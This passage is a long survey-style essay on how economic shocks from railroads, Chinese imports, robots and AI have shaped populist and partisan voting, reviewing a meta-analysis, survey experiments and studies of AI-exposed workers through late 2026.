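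Later in the century, American farmers who lost out to a new technology could vote. Between 1870 and 1890, railroads cut the cost of moving crops and brought distant farms into competition with each other. *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism* (Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera, 2026) finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's exposure to this competition added nearly 3 percentage points to the vote for the People's Party, or Populists, in the 1894 congressional elections. The effect was concentrated in counties that depended heavily on a few crops.

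The railroads changed farmers' markets but did not replace their labor, so this episode resembles the China shock as much as the arrival of robots. Many farmers blamed their troubles on the monetary system and wanted free silver, the unlimited coining of silver alongside gold. This would have raised crop prices and made debts easier to repay. In 1896 the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan, who campaigned for silver and appealed to the Populists. Bryan lost, and the election settled the question in favor of gold for a generation, according to VoxEU's *Populists at the polls*.

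The People's Party soon faded. Anelli and colleagues attribute its rise to a loss of trust, as voters in the losing counties turned away from politicians who asked for freedom to use their judgment and toward those who promised specific policies. They think the party dissolved because the main parties took up its demands and had the money and institutions to make their promises believable. The demand for silver failed, but others succeeded, including a federal income tax. The researchers suggest that modern populism may have lasted longer because governments today have less room to act. A single movement from the 1890s cannot establish that, but it does show that an established party can absorb a revolt against economic change.

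### How robots differ from Chinese imports

Robots probably reduced US employment less than Chinese imports did. If every robot in use in 2015 had the effect Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, robots would have lowered the employment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's figures for Chinese imports imply a drop of about 1.3 points by 2019. Both calculations are rough.

The effects on votes look much closer in size. Sixteen years of Chinese competition moved the presidential vote in more exposed counties about 1 point toward the Republicans. Four years of new robots moved it 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the estimate. The robot estimates may be this large because they also reflect other things about industrial counties in 2016, or because Trump appealed to such places more than earlier Republicans had. These explanations seem more likely than voters reacting more strongly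 to robots than to imports, since so few voters blame robots for their problems.

The two shocks also affected different places. Chinese imports did much of their damage in southern towns that made textiles and furniture, while robots went mainly to areas that made cars. This is why Michigan's result changes by almost 4 points in the scenario with almost no new robots, while Pennsylvania's changes by less than 1. Adjusting for Chinese imports and for jobs that firms could move abroad or automate with computers hardly changed the estimated effect of robots, so that estimate does not simply reflect the effect of imports.

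Import competition closed factories and ruined whole industrial districts. But firms that buy robots usually grow, so the people who lose from automation may live near a profitable plant. Colantone sees some reason for optimism here, because governments can tax successful firms' income to help the losers and rebuild regional economies. The winners are also nearby, with votes and money of their own.

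In Western Europe, robots and Chinese imports both helped the radical right. The American evidence is harder to compare. Exposure to Chinese imports first helped Democrats and later moved politics toward both ends of the political spectrum, but the robot study covers only the change from 2012 to 2016, so it doesn't show whether robots helped Democrats earlier or also strengthened the party's left wing.

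Automation may not always help the right. In a survey of more than 20,000 people in 18 Latin American countries, Prieto and Titelman found that people who expected robots to take their jobs within ten years placed themselves further to the left, largely because they felt economically insecure. They were also more willing to accept an undemocratic government if it solved problems. The survey measured fear of robots rather than exposure to them, and only at one point in 2020. But it suggests that whether people move left or right depends partly on the country, while the weaker attachment to democracy appears in both regions.

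## How much of populism do economic shocks explain, and by what route?

Most studies of Chinese imports and robots find that a single shock moved the vote by a few percentage points at most. Populist parties have grown by far more than that in many countries, so other causes must have contributed. Researchers still disagree about whether economic disruption or cultural change did more, as the think tank Equitable Growth notes in *Countering right-wing populism* (2025).

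### What 36 studies found

*The populist backlash against globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) is the first meta-analysis of whether economic insecurity causes populism, meaning that it combines the results of many studies of that question. It defines economic insecurity as the risk of economic loss from unpredictable events, so the term includes people who have not lost anything yet.

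A 2022 search of three academic databases found 788 different papers. Papers qualified if they used original data, related some form of insecurity to populist voting or attitudes, and used a method that separates cause from coincidence, such as an instrumental variable or an experiment. Seventeen qualified, and their references, recent reviews and a further search supplied 19 more. Thirteen of the 36 were about import competition, and others were about unemployment, public spending cuts, bank failures, automation or foreign-currency debt. Most covered Western Europe or North America and measured support for the radical right.

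All 36 studies found that insecurity increased populism in at least one test. Of the 144 estimates Scheiring and colleagues collected from them, 96 showed a statistically significant increase in populism, 7 showed a significant decrease, and 41 were not significant.

The studies measured things too different to average into a single number of votes, so the researchers converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other influences. The average was 0.058. This figure helps show whether a link exists, but gives little indication of how many votes economic shocks moved.

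Researchers and journals tend to publish striking results more readily than weak ones, which can make a weak effect look strong. Scheiring and colleagues checked for this publication bias by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. Without it, imprecise estimates should miss the true effect widely in both directions. Here they missed mostly on the high side, while the precise ones lay closer to zero, as one would expect if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The researchers also checked whether too many results fell just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. One test found no sudden jump there, but several others did find too many.

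Correcting for the bias lowered the average partial correlation to 0.016. In a study of 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.058 would be almost six times its standard error, while one of 0.016 would be only 1.6 times its standard error, which most journals would treat as possibly due to chance. The 144 estimates together still show an effect above zero, but a single study of that size could easily miss it.

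### What "a third" means

According to the meta-analysis, economic insecurity explains around one third of recent surges in populism. Suppose a populist party rises from 9% of the vote to 21%. Insecurity would account for 4 of those 12 points, so the party would have reached 17% if people had felt as secure as before. Those 4 points are about a fifth of the party's total vote, so the estimate does not mean that a third of its voters chose it because of insecurity.

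This figure of a third kept recurring in the individual studies. Scheiring and colleagues did not calculate it by pooling their 144 estimates, so they could not correct it for publication bias, which has probably inflated it.

Economic and cultural causes can also combine to produce the same votes, so the figure does not leave exactly two thirds for culture and everything else. Suppose the party gained those 4 points only in towns where a factory had closed and where it also campaigned against immigration. If either had been missing, it would have stayed at 17%. An economist who studied the closures and a political scientist who studied the campaign could then both claim to have explained all 4 points.

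### How much survives the criticism

*Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a blog post about the meta-analysis, accepts that the economy matters but doubts the familiar story of closed factories and angry workers. It cites a count by Scheiring and colleagues of how often each kind of shock had the expected effect. Imports and job insecurity did so only a little more than half the time.

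| Estimates of the effect of insecurity | Number | Positive and significant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 67% |
| On right-wing populism | 100 | 65% |
| On left-wing populism | 15 | 40% |
| Of import competition | 47 | 60% |
| Of uncertainty about jobs | 42 | 57% |

Counting this way is crude, because a small sample can hide a real effect. Some of the failures to find an effect also come from voters who reacted in opposite directions. Baccini and Weymouth's *Gone For Good* (2021) found that White Americans exposed to the loss of manufacturing turned to Donald Trump in 2016, while exposed non-White voters supported the Democrats more. Averaging the two groups would make it look as if neither reacted much.

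The post makes a stronger point about feelings of hardship. These feelings and cuts in public spending predicted populism most consistently. But voters often misjudge the national economy, and their opinion of it affects their vote more than their own finances do. Some of what the meta-analysis counts as economic insecurity may therefore be pessimism that people picked up from the news or their party.

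The political scientist Yotam Margalit had already argued more broadly, in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019), that insecurity explains only a modest share of populist support. Margalit's column *Economic causes of populism* illustrates this with the Brexit referendum, which Leave won with 52% of the vote. If insecurity added 3 points, it changed the result, since Leave would otherwise have lost with 49%. But 49 of every 52 Leave voters would have voted the same way without it. Margalit distinguishes a factor's ability to change the result ("outcome significance") from its ability to explain the whole vote ("explanatory significance"), and thinks economists keep confusing the two.

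Whether a shift in votes changes an election result depends on the electoral system. Margalit notes that under proportional representation, populists often take votes from other parties on their own side, which barely affects the balance between left and right.

Part of this dispute disappears once both sides specify whether they are explaining a populist party's growth or its total vote. In the example of the party that rose from 9% to 21%, insecurity explains a third of the growth but only a fifth of the total vote. An economist could call that effect large and Margalit could call it modest, even if they agreed on how many votes insecurity explains.

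Margalit points out that in surveys, a person's job and finances are weak predictors of whether that person votes for populists. Scheiring and colleagues reply that such surveys are good at identifying lasting traits of populist voters but poor at explaining why populist support grows. If 20% of a country held strongly nationalist views in both 2000 and 2016, those views could predict very well who voted for a nationalist party in 2016 but could not explain why the party did better than in 2000. The views had not become more common, so something else must have made people act on them.

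Margalit also points out that many populist voters care most about immigration, and that studies consistently find this concern has little to do with their own wages or jobs. He thinks people who dislike social change may become gloomy about the economy as a result. Six of the 36 studies found the reverse, with economic insecurity making people more nationalist or more hostile to liberal values and so more likely to vote for populists. Both could happen at once, and Margalit's explanation is most plausible for studies that rely on how people say they feel.

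Economic shocks raise support for populists and can decide a close election. They probably account for less than a third of the recent growth in populism and a smaller share of the total populist vote. These estimates could be too low, since comparisons between places miss nationwide effects.

### Falling status

Many people who lose out to imports or machines do not ask for higher taxes on the winners and larger transfers to themselves, as they would if they voted only according to their income. This is partly because they worry about their standing as well as their money. Suppose a bank clerk earns $40,000 throughout a decade in which the average salary in town rises from $40,000 to $55,000. If prices have not changed, the clerk is no poorer, but has fallen from the middle of the town's pay scale to somewhere near the bottom.

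In a 2020 study, the political scientist Thomas Kurer examined workers who keep their routine jobs but lose ground and turn to right-wing populists. Scheiring and colleagues cite his work as evidence that populist support comes from people who still have something to lose. They add that a loss of status seems to predict a populist vote better than unemployment does.

A study of 11 countries by Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny, as summarized by the British research institute IFOW, found that workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, mostly at the expense of the mainstream right. The radical right did best among people who were just about managing and feared a decline, while those already in hardship tended to lose interest in politics. According to the summary, it is difficult to measure how much risk people think they face.

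These voters have little reason to want a more generous welfare state, because they do not qualify for most of its benefits and needing them would confirm the decline they fear. Radical-right parties instead offer them what IFOW describes as a nostalgic return to a past before the new technology.

Status also affects how people think about AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed more than 6,000 people in Britain and the United States and sorted them by what they wanted from work. Those who worked mainly for money were the most anxious about AI overall, but those who valued status or community worried more about their own jobs.

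People can lose status for economic or cultural reasons, so falling status does not settle the argument between the two explanations. Margalit stresses the spread of university education, growing ethnic diversity and the decline of traditional values, which have left many older, White and less educated people feeling that the country no longer looks up to them. That may make a factory closure hurt them more than it would have in 1970.

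### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

People who lose a job may misjudge who is responsible. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) gave participants in online surveys different explanations for layoffs, including new technology, falling demand, bad management and three kinds of outsourcing to other countries. Reading about layoffs sharply increased support for government action, but most of the increase was for trade protection. Bad management was the only explanation that made people want larger transfers to workers.

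Their result suggests that people ask for compensation when they can blame someone at home for mismanagement. Few people blame automation on mismanagement at home. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) reports a 2022 experiment in which 2,977 Americans read about a food company that was laying off 20% of its workers. One group read that machines would replace those workers, and another read no explanation. Knowing about the machines did not raise support for retraining, financial help, regulation or taxes on firms, but it made people more likely to think that the company was justified.

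Both groups read about the layoffs, so the comparison shows only the effect of naming the cause. Close to three quarters of those who read no explanation already supported retraining and financial help, so there was limited room for support to grow. Readers of the automation story also became more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

Ladreit found that, among people who read no explanation for the layoffs, those who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to want tariffs and limits on immigration. Among people who read about machines, this difference disappeared. The result is for one subgroup and needs to be replicated, but it fits the idea that some hostility to foreigners comes from people mistaking what caused job losses.

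The mistake would explain why robots can increase support for tariffs and border controls, even though these policies don't address automation. Ladreit cites research by Nicole Wu that also links automation to demands for limits on trade and immigration. But when Wu had people read about automation in an experiment, their average support for such limits did not change, though they became more supportive of restricting companies' use of new technology. People's existing views about foreigners may matter more than anything they read about a particular layoff.

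Correcting the mistake might reduce nationalism but would not necessarily produce support for redistribution. In Ladreit's experiment, people who learned the true cause did not turn against the company or ask the government for more.

### Staying home

Some people react to insecurity by giving up on voting. In *Economic insecurity and the demand for populism in Europe*, Guiso, Herrera and colleagues (2024) used surveys of more than 140,000 Europeans between 2002 and 2018, and measured insecurity by recent unemployment, difficulty living on current income and low-skilled work in manufacturing. Slightly over 70% of the most insecure third voted, compared with more than 84% of the most secure third. Among those who voted, the populist share was above 15% in the most insecure third and below 10% in the most secure.

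A populist party's vote share can rise when turnout falls, even if the party attracts no new voters. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 adults vote and 120 of them, or 15%, choose a populist party. After a recession, 760 vote and the party gets 130 votes, or 17.1%. If 800 people had still voted, 130 votes would have been 16.3%. The 10 extra votes explain about 60% of the party's gain, and the drop in turnout explains the rest.

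Guiso and colleagues found almost the same split in real data. When insecurity rises by one standard deviation, a voter becomes 15% more likely than usual to choose a populist party. Lower turnout accounts for 38% of that increase. Studies that look only at people who voted miss the change in who votes, and the researchers think this omission is one reason others have concluded that economic conditions hardly matter.

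Insecurity raises the populist vote partly by lowering people's trust in political parties. People who trust parties less are more likely to stay home, or to choose a populist if they do vote. Lower trust raises the populist vote somewhat more than insecurity does, and a quarter of that increase comes through turnout. Hostility to immigration has an effect of similar size, but only 7% of it comes through turnout.

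Guiso and colleagues used election-day weather as an instrument to separate the decision to vote from the choice of party, since rain keeps some people at home but should not change which party they prefer. Insecure people may still differ from secure people in ways the survey did not record, and the researchers accept that these differences could play a role.

Economic insecurity does not lower turnout everywhere. In the United States, turnout rose more in districts that faced more competition from Chinese imports. Where insecurity does lower turnout, parties have less reason to offer redistribution, because the people with the most to gain from it stop voting.

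### Weak unions and missing offers

Voters can choose only from the policies that parties offer. Scheiring and colleagues cite studies showing that center-left parties lost working-class voters when they moved right on economic policy. Without an economic program aimed at them, these voters were easier to win over with nationalist appeals. In Italy, people harmed by trade had been voting for the radical right, but many switched to the Five Star Movement, a populist party that was not clearly left or right, once it appeared.

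Unions once gave factory workers another way to respond, and Anelli and colleagues think robots weakened them in Europe. Fear of automation can still make workers more interested in unions. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, a survey experiment with 4,284 American workers, Golin and Rauh (2022) told some of them how likely their jobs were to disappear. Those who learned that the risk was at least 50 percentage points higher than they had thought became 9.3 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union or remain in one, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

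Parties have offered little on automation either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that parties in Europe and the United States gave automation and AI little space in their programs, although in late 2024 about 64% of people in the United States, Germany and Italy wanted politicians to act on them.

### Does fear of automation raise demand for redistribution?

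In the most direct test of this, Golin and Rauh asked workers aged 24 to 54 in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to robots, automation or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Workers who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third. That gap of at least 18 points suggests that automation could substantially increase demand for redistribution.

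But fearful workers may want higher taxes for other reasons, such as being younger or less educated. So Golin and Rauh told a random half of the workers what other people in the same occupation had estimated in 2020. This was good news for workers who had been more pessimistic than their colleagues and bad news for the more optimistic. If the estimate was 100 points higher than a worker's own, the worker's preferred tax rate rose by 1.9 points, about a tenth of the gap in preferred rates between fearful and fearless workers.

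That comparison slightly understates the effect of fear, because people don't fully believe a new number when they read it. Very bad news had a larger effect, raising the preferred tax rate by 4 points and the preferred basic income by much more. Good news had no clear effect on demand for redistribution. Neither kind of news changed populist attitudes overall or shifted workers toward either party, but there were signs that worse news made them less likely to vote.

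Other experiments have found even smaller effects. Ladreit describes a study by Baobao Zhang in which Americans learned how likely they were to lose their job to automation. They revised their views of the threat but not their views on redistribution, immigration or trade. Zhang and Anil Menon later surveyed 2,440 Americans and told them that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), none of these dates meaningfully changed support for retraining or a basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe. The survey took place in March 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so the same forecasts might sound more credible today.

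An average effect can be close to zero because two groups moved in opposite directions. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation and jobs. The information made people less worried, but it moved their policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Most participants thought technology threatened employment in general, but only a quarter were worried about their own prospects.

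Where information does increase demand for action, people often want to slow the technology down rather than share its gains. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of AI doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly found that respondents who saw AI as a threat were more likely to favor delaying job losses over helping workers adapt.

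Battiston and colleagues also tested political messages. They showed some of their 11,418 participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. Support for redistribution rose slightly after all three. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing. The researchers think this helps to explain why politicians have avoided the subject. More than 40% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed a real one online.

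These experiments had people read a paragraph in a survey, so they cannot show how people would react to losing their jobs. But they are evidence against the idea that warnings about automation will be enough to build a majority for redistribution before the job losses happen.

### When shocks push voters left

Economic shocks have sometimes helped the left. In the 2000s, Americans in counties exposed to Chinese imports moved toward the Democrats, who were then more opposed to trade agreements than Republicans were. People hurt by imports could vote for protection without voting for the radical right.

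The kind of shock also matters. In *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, Rodrik observes that populism has mostly been left-wing in Latin America and right-wing in Europe. He traces the difference to which part of globalization people notice most. If they mainly notice foreign investment, finance and trade, politicians can turn the poor against the rich or foreign companies, but if they mainly notice immigration, it is easier to turn natives against newcomers. Southern Europe partly fits, since left-wing populism grew there during the financial crisis. The United States fits less well, because trade also helped Trump, a right-wing populist.

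The same shock can affect different people's votes in different ways. In Brazil, uncertainty about jobs made men more likely to vote for the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro and women less likely to, according to one of the studies Scheiring and colleagues reviewed. Non-White Americans turned to the Democrats when factories closed. Radical-right parties promise to restore the standing of men and of the native-born majority, a promise that has less appeal for people who never had that standing.

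How people understand the loss also matters. Golin and Rauh cite the finding that blaming bad management raises demand for transfers, and an experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which describing automation as unfair increased support for redistribution. In another experiment, by Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos, reading about automation and inequality had little effect on most people's views on redistribution, but it did change the views of those who had recently suffered a setback at work.

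Using generative AI may have a similar effect even when it doesn't make people fear for their jobs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 British adults, some of whom used the technology. Those who did liked it more afterwards and felt no greater risk to their jobs, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy. A short session with a chatbot may not have lasting effects.

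The workers who received very bad news from Golin and Rauh placed themselves about one point further left on a 21-point scale and became more likely to call inequality a problem. But they were no more likely to say they would vote for a Democrat.

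## How are workers exposed to AI changing their politics?

By late 2026, many office workers were using AI every week, and researchers had begun to compare the politics of people whose work AI can do with everyone else's. AI had still put few people out of work, so these studies mostly record how voters respond to what they expect from it.

### How many jobs had AI taken?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (Associated Press, *November jobs report*, 2026). Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One economist still called the figures "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a backlash once unemployment has risen by two points, which from this level would mean about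 6%.

The unemployment rate can miss some job losses. It fell in November because people stopped looking for work, and the labor force shrank by about 178,000. If 5 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed and one of them gives up looking, the rate drops from 5% to about 4%, although nobody has found a job. Many workers displaced by robots left the labor force this way. But people also leave it to retire or study, and the monthly figures do not show how many left because of AI.

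Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their age group's employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the employment gap between the exposed and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, the same gap would mean that it had fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones. Firms can also create such a gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer graduates.

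*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. The count begins in May 2023, and only about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The total could be too high, because companies may blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, or too low, because companies that quietly stop hiring announce no layoffs. It is less than a tenth of the 2.4 million jobs that Americans lost to Chinese competition by 2011.

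Goldman's economists say that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has not arrived but expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). In a 37-country Pew Research Center survey, more people thought AI would eliminate jobs than thought it would create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

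People worry much less about their own jobs than about the economy. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that only 12% of American workers thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. Voters who fear for the economy but not for their own jobs may want the government to act even if they don't feel they need its help.

### Who is exposed

Bloom and Makridis used surveys of more than 17,000 workers by the polling company Gallup in 2024 and 2025. They matched each worker's occupation to an estimate of how much of the work a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up:

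**Exposure of an occupation = share of tasks that a language model could do in half the time + ½ × share of tasks where it would also need extra software**

Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time needed for three of them, and with extra software it could do the same for another four. The job's exposure is 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5.

By this measure, Democrats work in slightly more exposed jobs than Republicans, with averages of 0.46 and 0.43 in late 2025. Democrats also used AI more, with 27.8% using it at least weekly compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap in use nearly vanished among people with the same level of education, and the gap in exposure vanished among people with the same education in the same industry. In the sample, 57% of Democratic workers had finished college, compared with 30% of Republican workers. Among people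 with similar backgrounds in similar jobs, Democrats were about 2 percentage points less likely to use AI often. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to fear losing their own job to AI.

The counties most exposed to AI also tend to vote Democratic. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) measured each county's exposure by combining its mix of occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They gave tasks that people hand over to the AI twice as much weight as tasks that people do together with it. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although most American counties vote Republican. The 62 include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. Between 14% and 19% of their workers are in occupations where people already use AI more to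 automate tasks than to assist with them.

Muro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and that education was making these places vote Democratic long before AI arrived. They still expect these places to have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era. Arizona and Georgia, both presidential swing states, are among the 15 most exposed states. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where robots and Chinese imports may have decided the 2016 election, are only moderately exposed.

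Exposure to AI also varies less from place to place than exposure to Chinese imports did. Muro and colleagues' scores range from about 10% in the least exposed states to 17% in the most exposed. Any job losses may therefore be less concentrated in particular towns, which could soften the political reaction.

The occupations most exposed to AI are very different from those that robots took over. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) presents a ranking of occupations by how many of their tasks AI can also perform. Education managers, psychologists, loan officers, university teachers, lawyers and legislators are near the top. Fitness instructors, house builders, gardeners and roofers are at the bottom.

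### How exposed workers vote

Using existing data and an original experiment, Lall (2026) finds in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without putting their jobs at much greater risk. People who expect a raise have less reason to want higher taxes and benefits. The populist right has increasingly promised generous welfare, so it loses support for the same reason as the left.

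These hopes have some basis. Bloom and Makridis cite an experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by about 40%, and those who had been doing worst gained the most. It is unclear whether workers or their employers will keep the benefit.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds nearly the opposite in Europe. Across 26 countries, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties. The study links this to lower trust in politics and a tendency to blame immigration for problems caused by technology. Other researchers have found the same pattern among people who lost out to robots.

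The study uses rounds of the European Social Survey from about 2016 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so these workers were not reacting to chatbots. It measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with what patented AI technology can do, but a patent may describe a machine that few employers have bought. Older software may also have already disrupted the occupations that score highly, in which case the study would partly be measuring the effects of earlier technology.

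In the United States, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, predicted that AI would help the left and found that it did. They measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and compared how that share and the presidential vote changed in 2,715 counties between 2020 and 2024. The Democrats lost the 2024 election, but their vote was an estimated 3.4 points higher in counties where the share rose by one standard deviation more (about one vacancy in a thousand) than in similar counties.

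The researchers give two explanations. The first is that new AI jobs improved the local economy, and voters rewarded President Joe Biden's Democratic Party. In counties where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote, the Democratic share rose by about 5 points. Survey data suggest that political moderates drove this change, as they became more favorable to Biden and were less likely to be unemployed. The second explanation applies to Democratic strongholds, where the gain was about 2 points. The new jobs there seem to have attracted more people with degrees, who tend to vote Democratic.

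The estimate is surprisingly large. Sixteen years of Chinese import competition shifted the presidential vote by about one point in more exposed counties relative to less exposed ones, and it is hard to see how one extra AI vacancy in a thousand could shift it three times as much. Places that attract AI employers probably have other advantages not measured in the data. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for education, the pandemic, robots and Chinese imports, and a check on the 2016 and 2020 elections, before AI was in wide use, supported their interpretation. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

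Inglese studied students and graduates, who may find that AI can do the jobs they trained for. The data come from repeated surveys of the same British people between 2017 and 2024. Inglese ranked 18 fields of study by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs are to AI and by how vacancies in those jobs changed. Students who enrolled before ChatGPT's release could not have known which fields it would affect, which makes it easier to separate ChatGPT's effect from their reasons for choosing a subject.

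People in fields more exposed to AI shifted slightly toward redistribution and the left. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised support for redistribution by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to two people in a hundred moving up one step. Several of the estimates could be due to chance. One of three measures of exposure showed a one-point gain for the Labour Party, and none showed a clear change in support for Reform UK, a radical-right party.

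| Study | Place and period | Measure of exposure | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lall | Western Europe | AI exposure of a person's occupation | Mainstream right |
| *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* | 26 European countries, about 2016–22 | Overlap between AI patents and an occupation's tasks | Radical right |
| Antoniades and colleagues | US counties, 2020–24 | Job advertisements asking for AI skills | Democrats, who held the presidency |
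| Inglese | Britain, 2017–24 | AI exposure of the jobs that graduates in each field usually take, and vacancies in them | Left-wing views, with little change in votes |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as exposure. A city full of insurance clerks scores high on a measure of what AI can do, but it may have almost no job advertisements for AI skills, while a city where firms are hiring machine-learning engineers has many. Antoniades and colleagues were therefore studying places where AI had created jobs, and they say they captured only the early stage of AI, before any large displacement. Their result does not show how the insurance clerks would vote if they were laid off.

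The studies' findings fit together better if voters respond to whether they gain or lose from AI. American voters rewarded the party in power where AI brought jobs. European workers who expected higher pay favored the mainstream right, which usually offers lower taxes. British graduates whose prospects worsened became slightly more supportive of redistribution. The European workers who turned to the radical right had less trust in politics, which would be consistent with feeling that they were losing. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, since none compares winners and losers from AI in the same country at the same time.

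Who was in government also matters. The left benefited in both the American and the British study, but the Democrats held the presidency in 2024, while Labour was in opposition until that July. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that the left was rewarded for a good economy only because a Democrat was president. Inglese thinks AI may lead people to vote against whoever is in office. If so, AI could help the right in one country and the left in another without changing anyone's ideology.

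Countries also differ in how much their citizens dislike AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. Left-wing hostility to AI was found mainly in the United States and Britain. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or did not know what they thought. Results from Britain or the United States may therefore be a poor guide to voters on the continent, many of whom have yet to make up their minds.

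Workers who do expect losses already show some signs of political alienation. The November 2026 version of *What is Work For?* extends its survey to 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. People who worked mainly for the money were the most negative overall about AI's political effects and the most supportive of redistribution and of dismantling existing political institutions. The survey cannot show that fear of AI caused the alienation, because general pessimism may explain both.

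### Why AI had not polarized voters by 2024

If AI divided people as immigration does, politicians who talked about it would probably push supporters and opponents further apart. In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy statements by an invented politician, which let them test this.

The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Participants could continue only after answering questions about what they had read.

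Most of them knew little about the subject. Only 24% knew that language models work by prediction, and only about 12% came close when estimating the number of robots per worker in their country. Still, two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to act | Mention job losses as a reason |
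|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them, which brought optimists and pessimists closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for government action only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Participants could also choose between an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition on Change.org. Of the few who signed one, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

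Battiston and colleagues point out that populists looking for angry voters would have found mostly moderates. Mainstream parties could not rely on their usual offers either, since warnings about AI did little to raise support for redistribution or for regulating large technology companies. Parties also could not tell which voters to court, because it was unclear who would win and lose in the long run. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their very different institutions.

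This moderation may not last. The statements increased polarization among some groups, including people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. Those in exposed jobs have the most at stake, and their number may grow. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference in policy views between those who had read a statement and those who had not. Cameron reports that by the 2026 midterm elections, opposition to data centers had become a campaign issue in parts of the United States.

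### Using AI and wanting to restrict it

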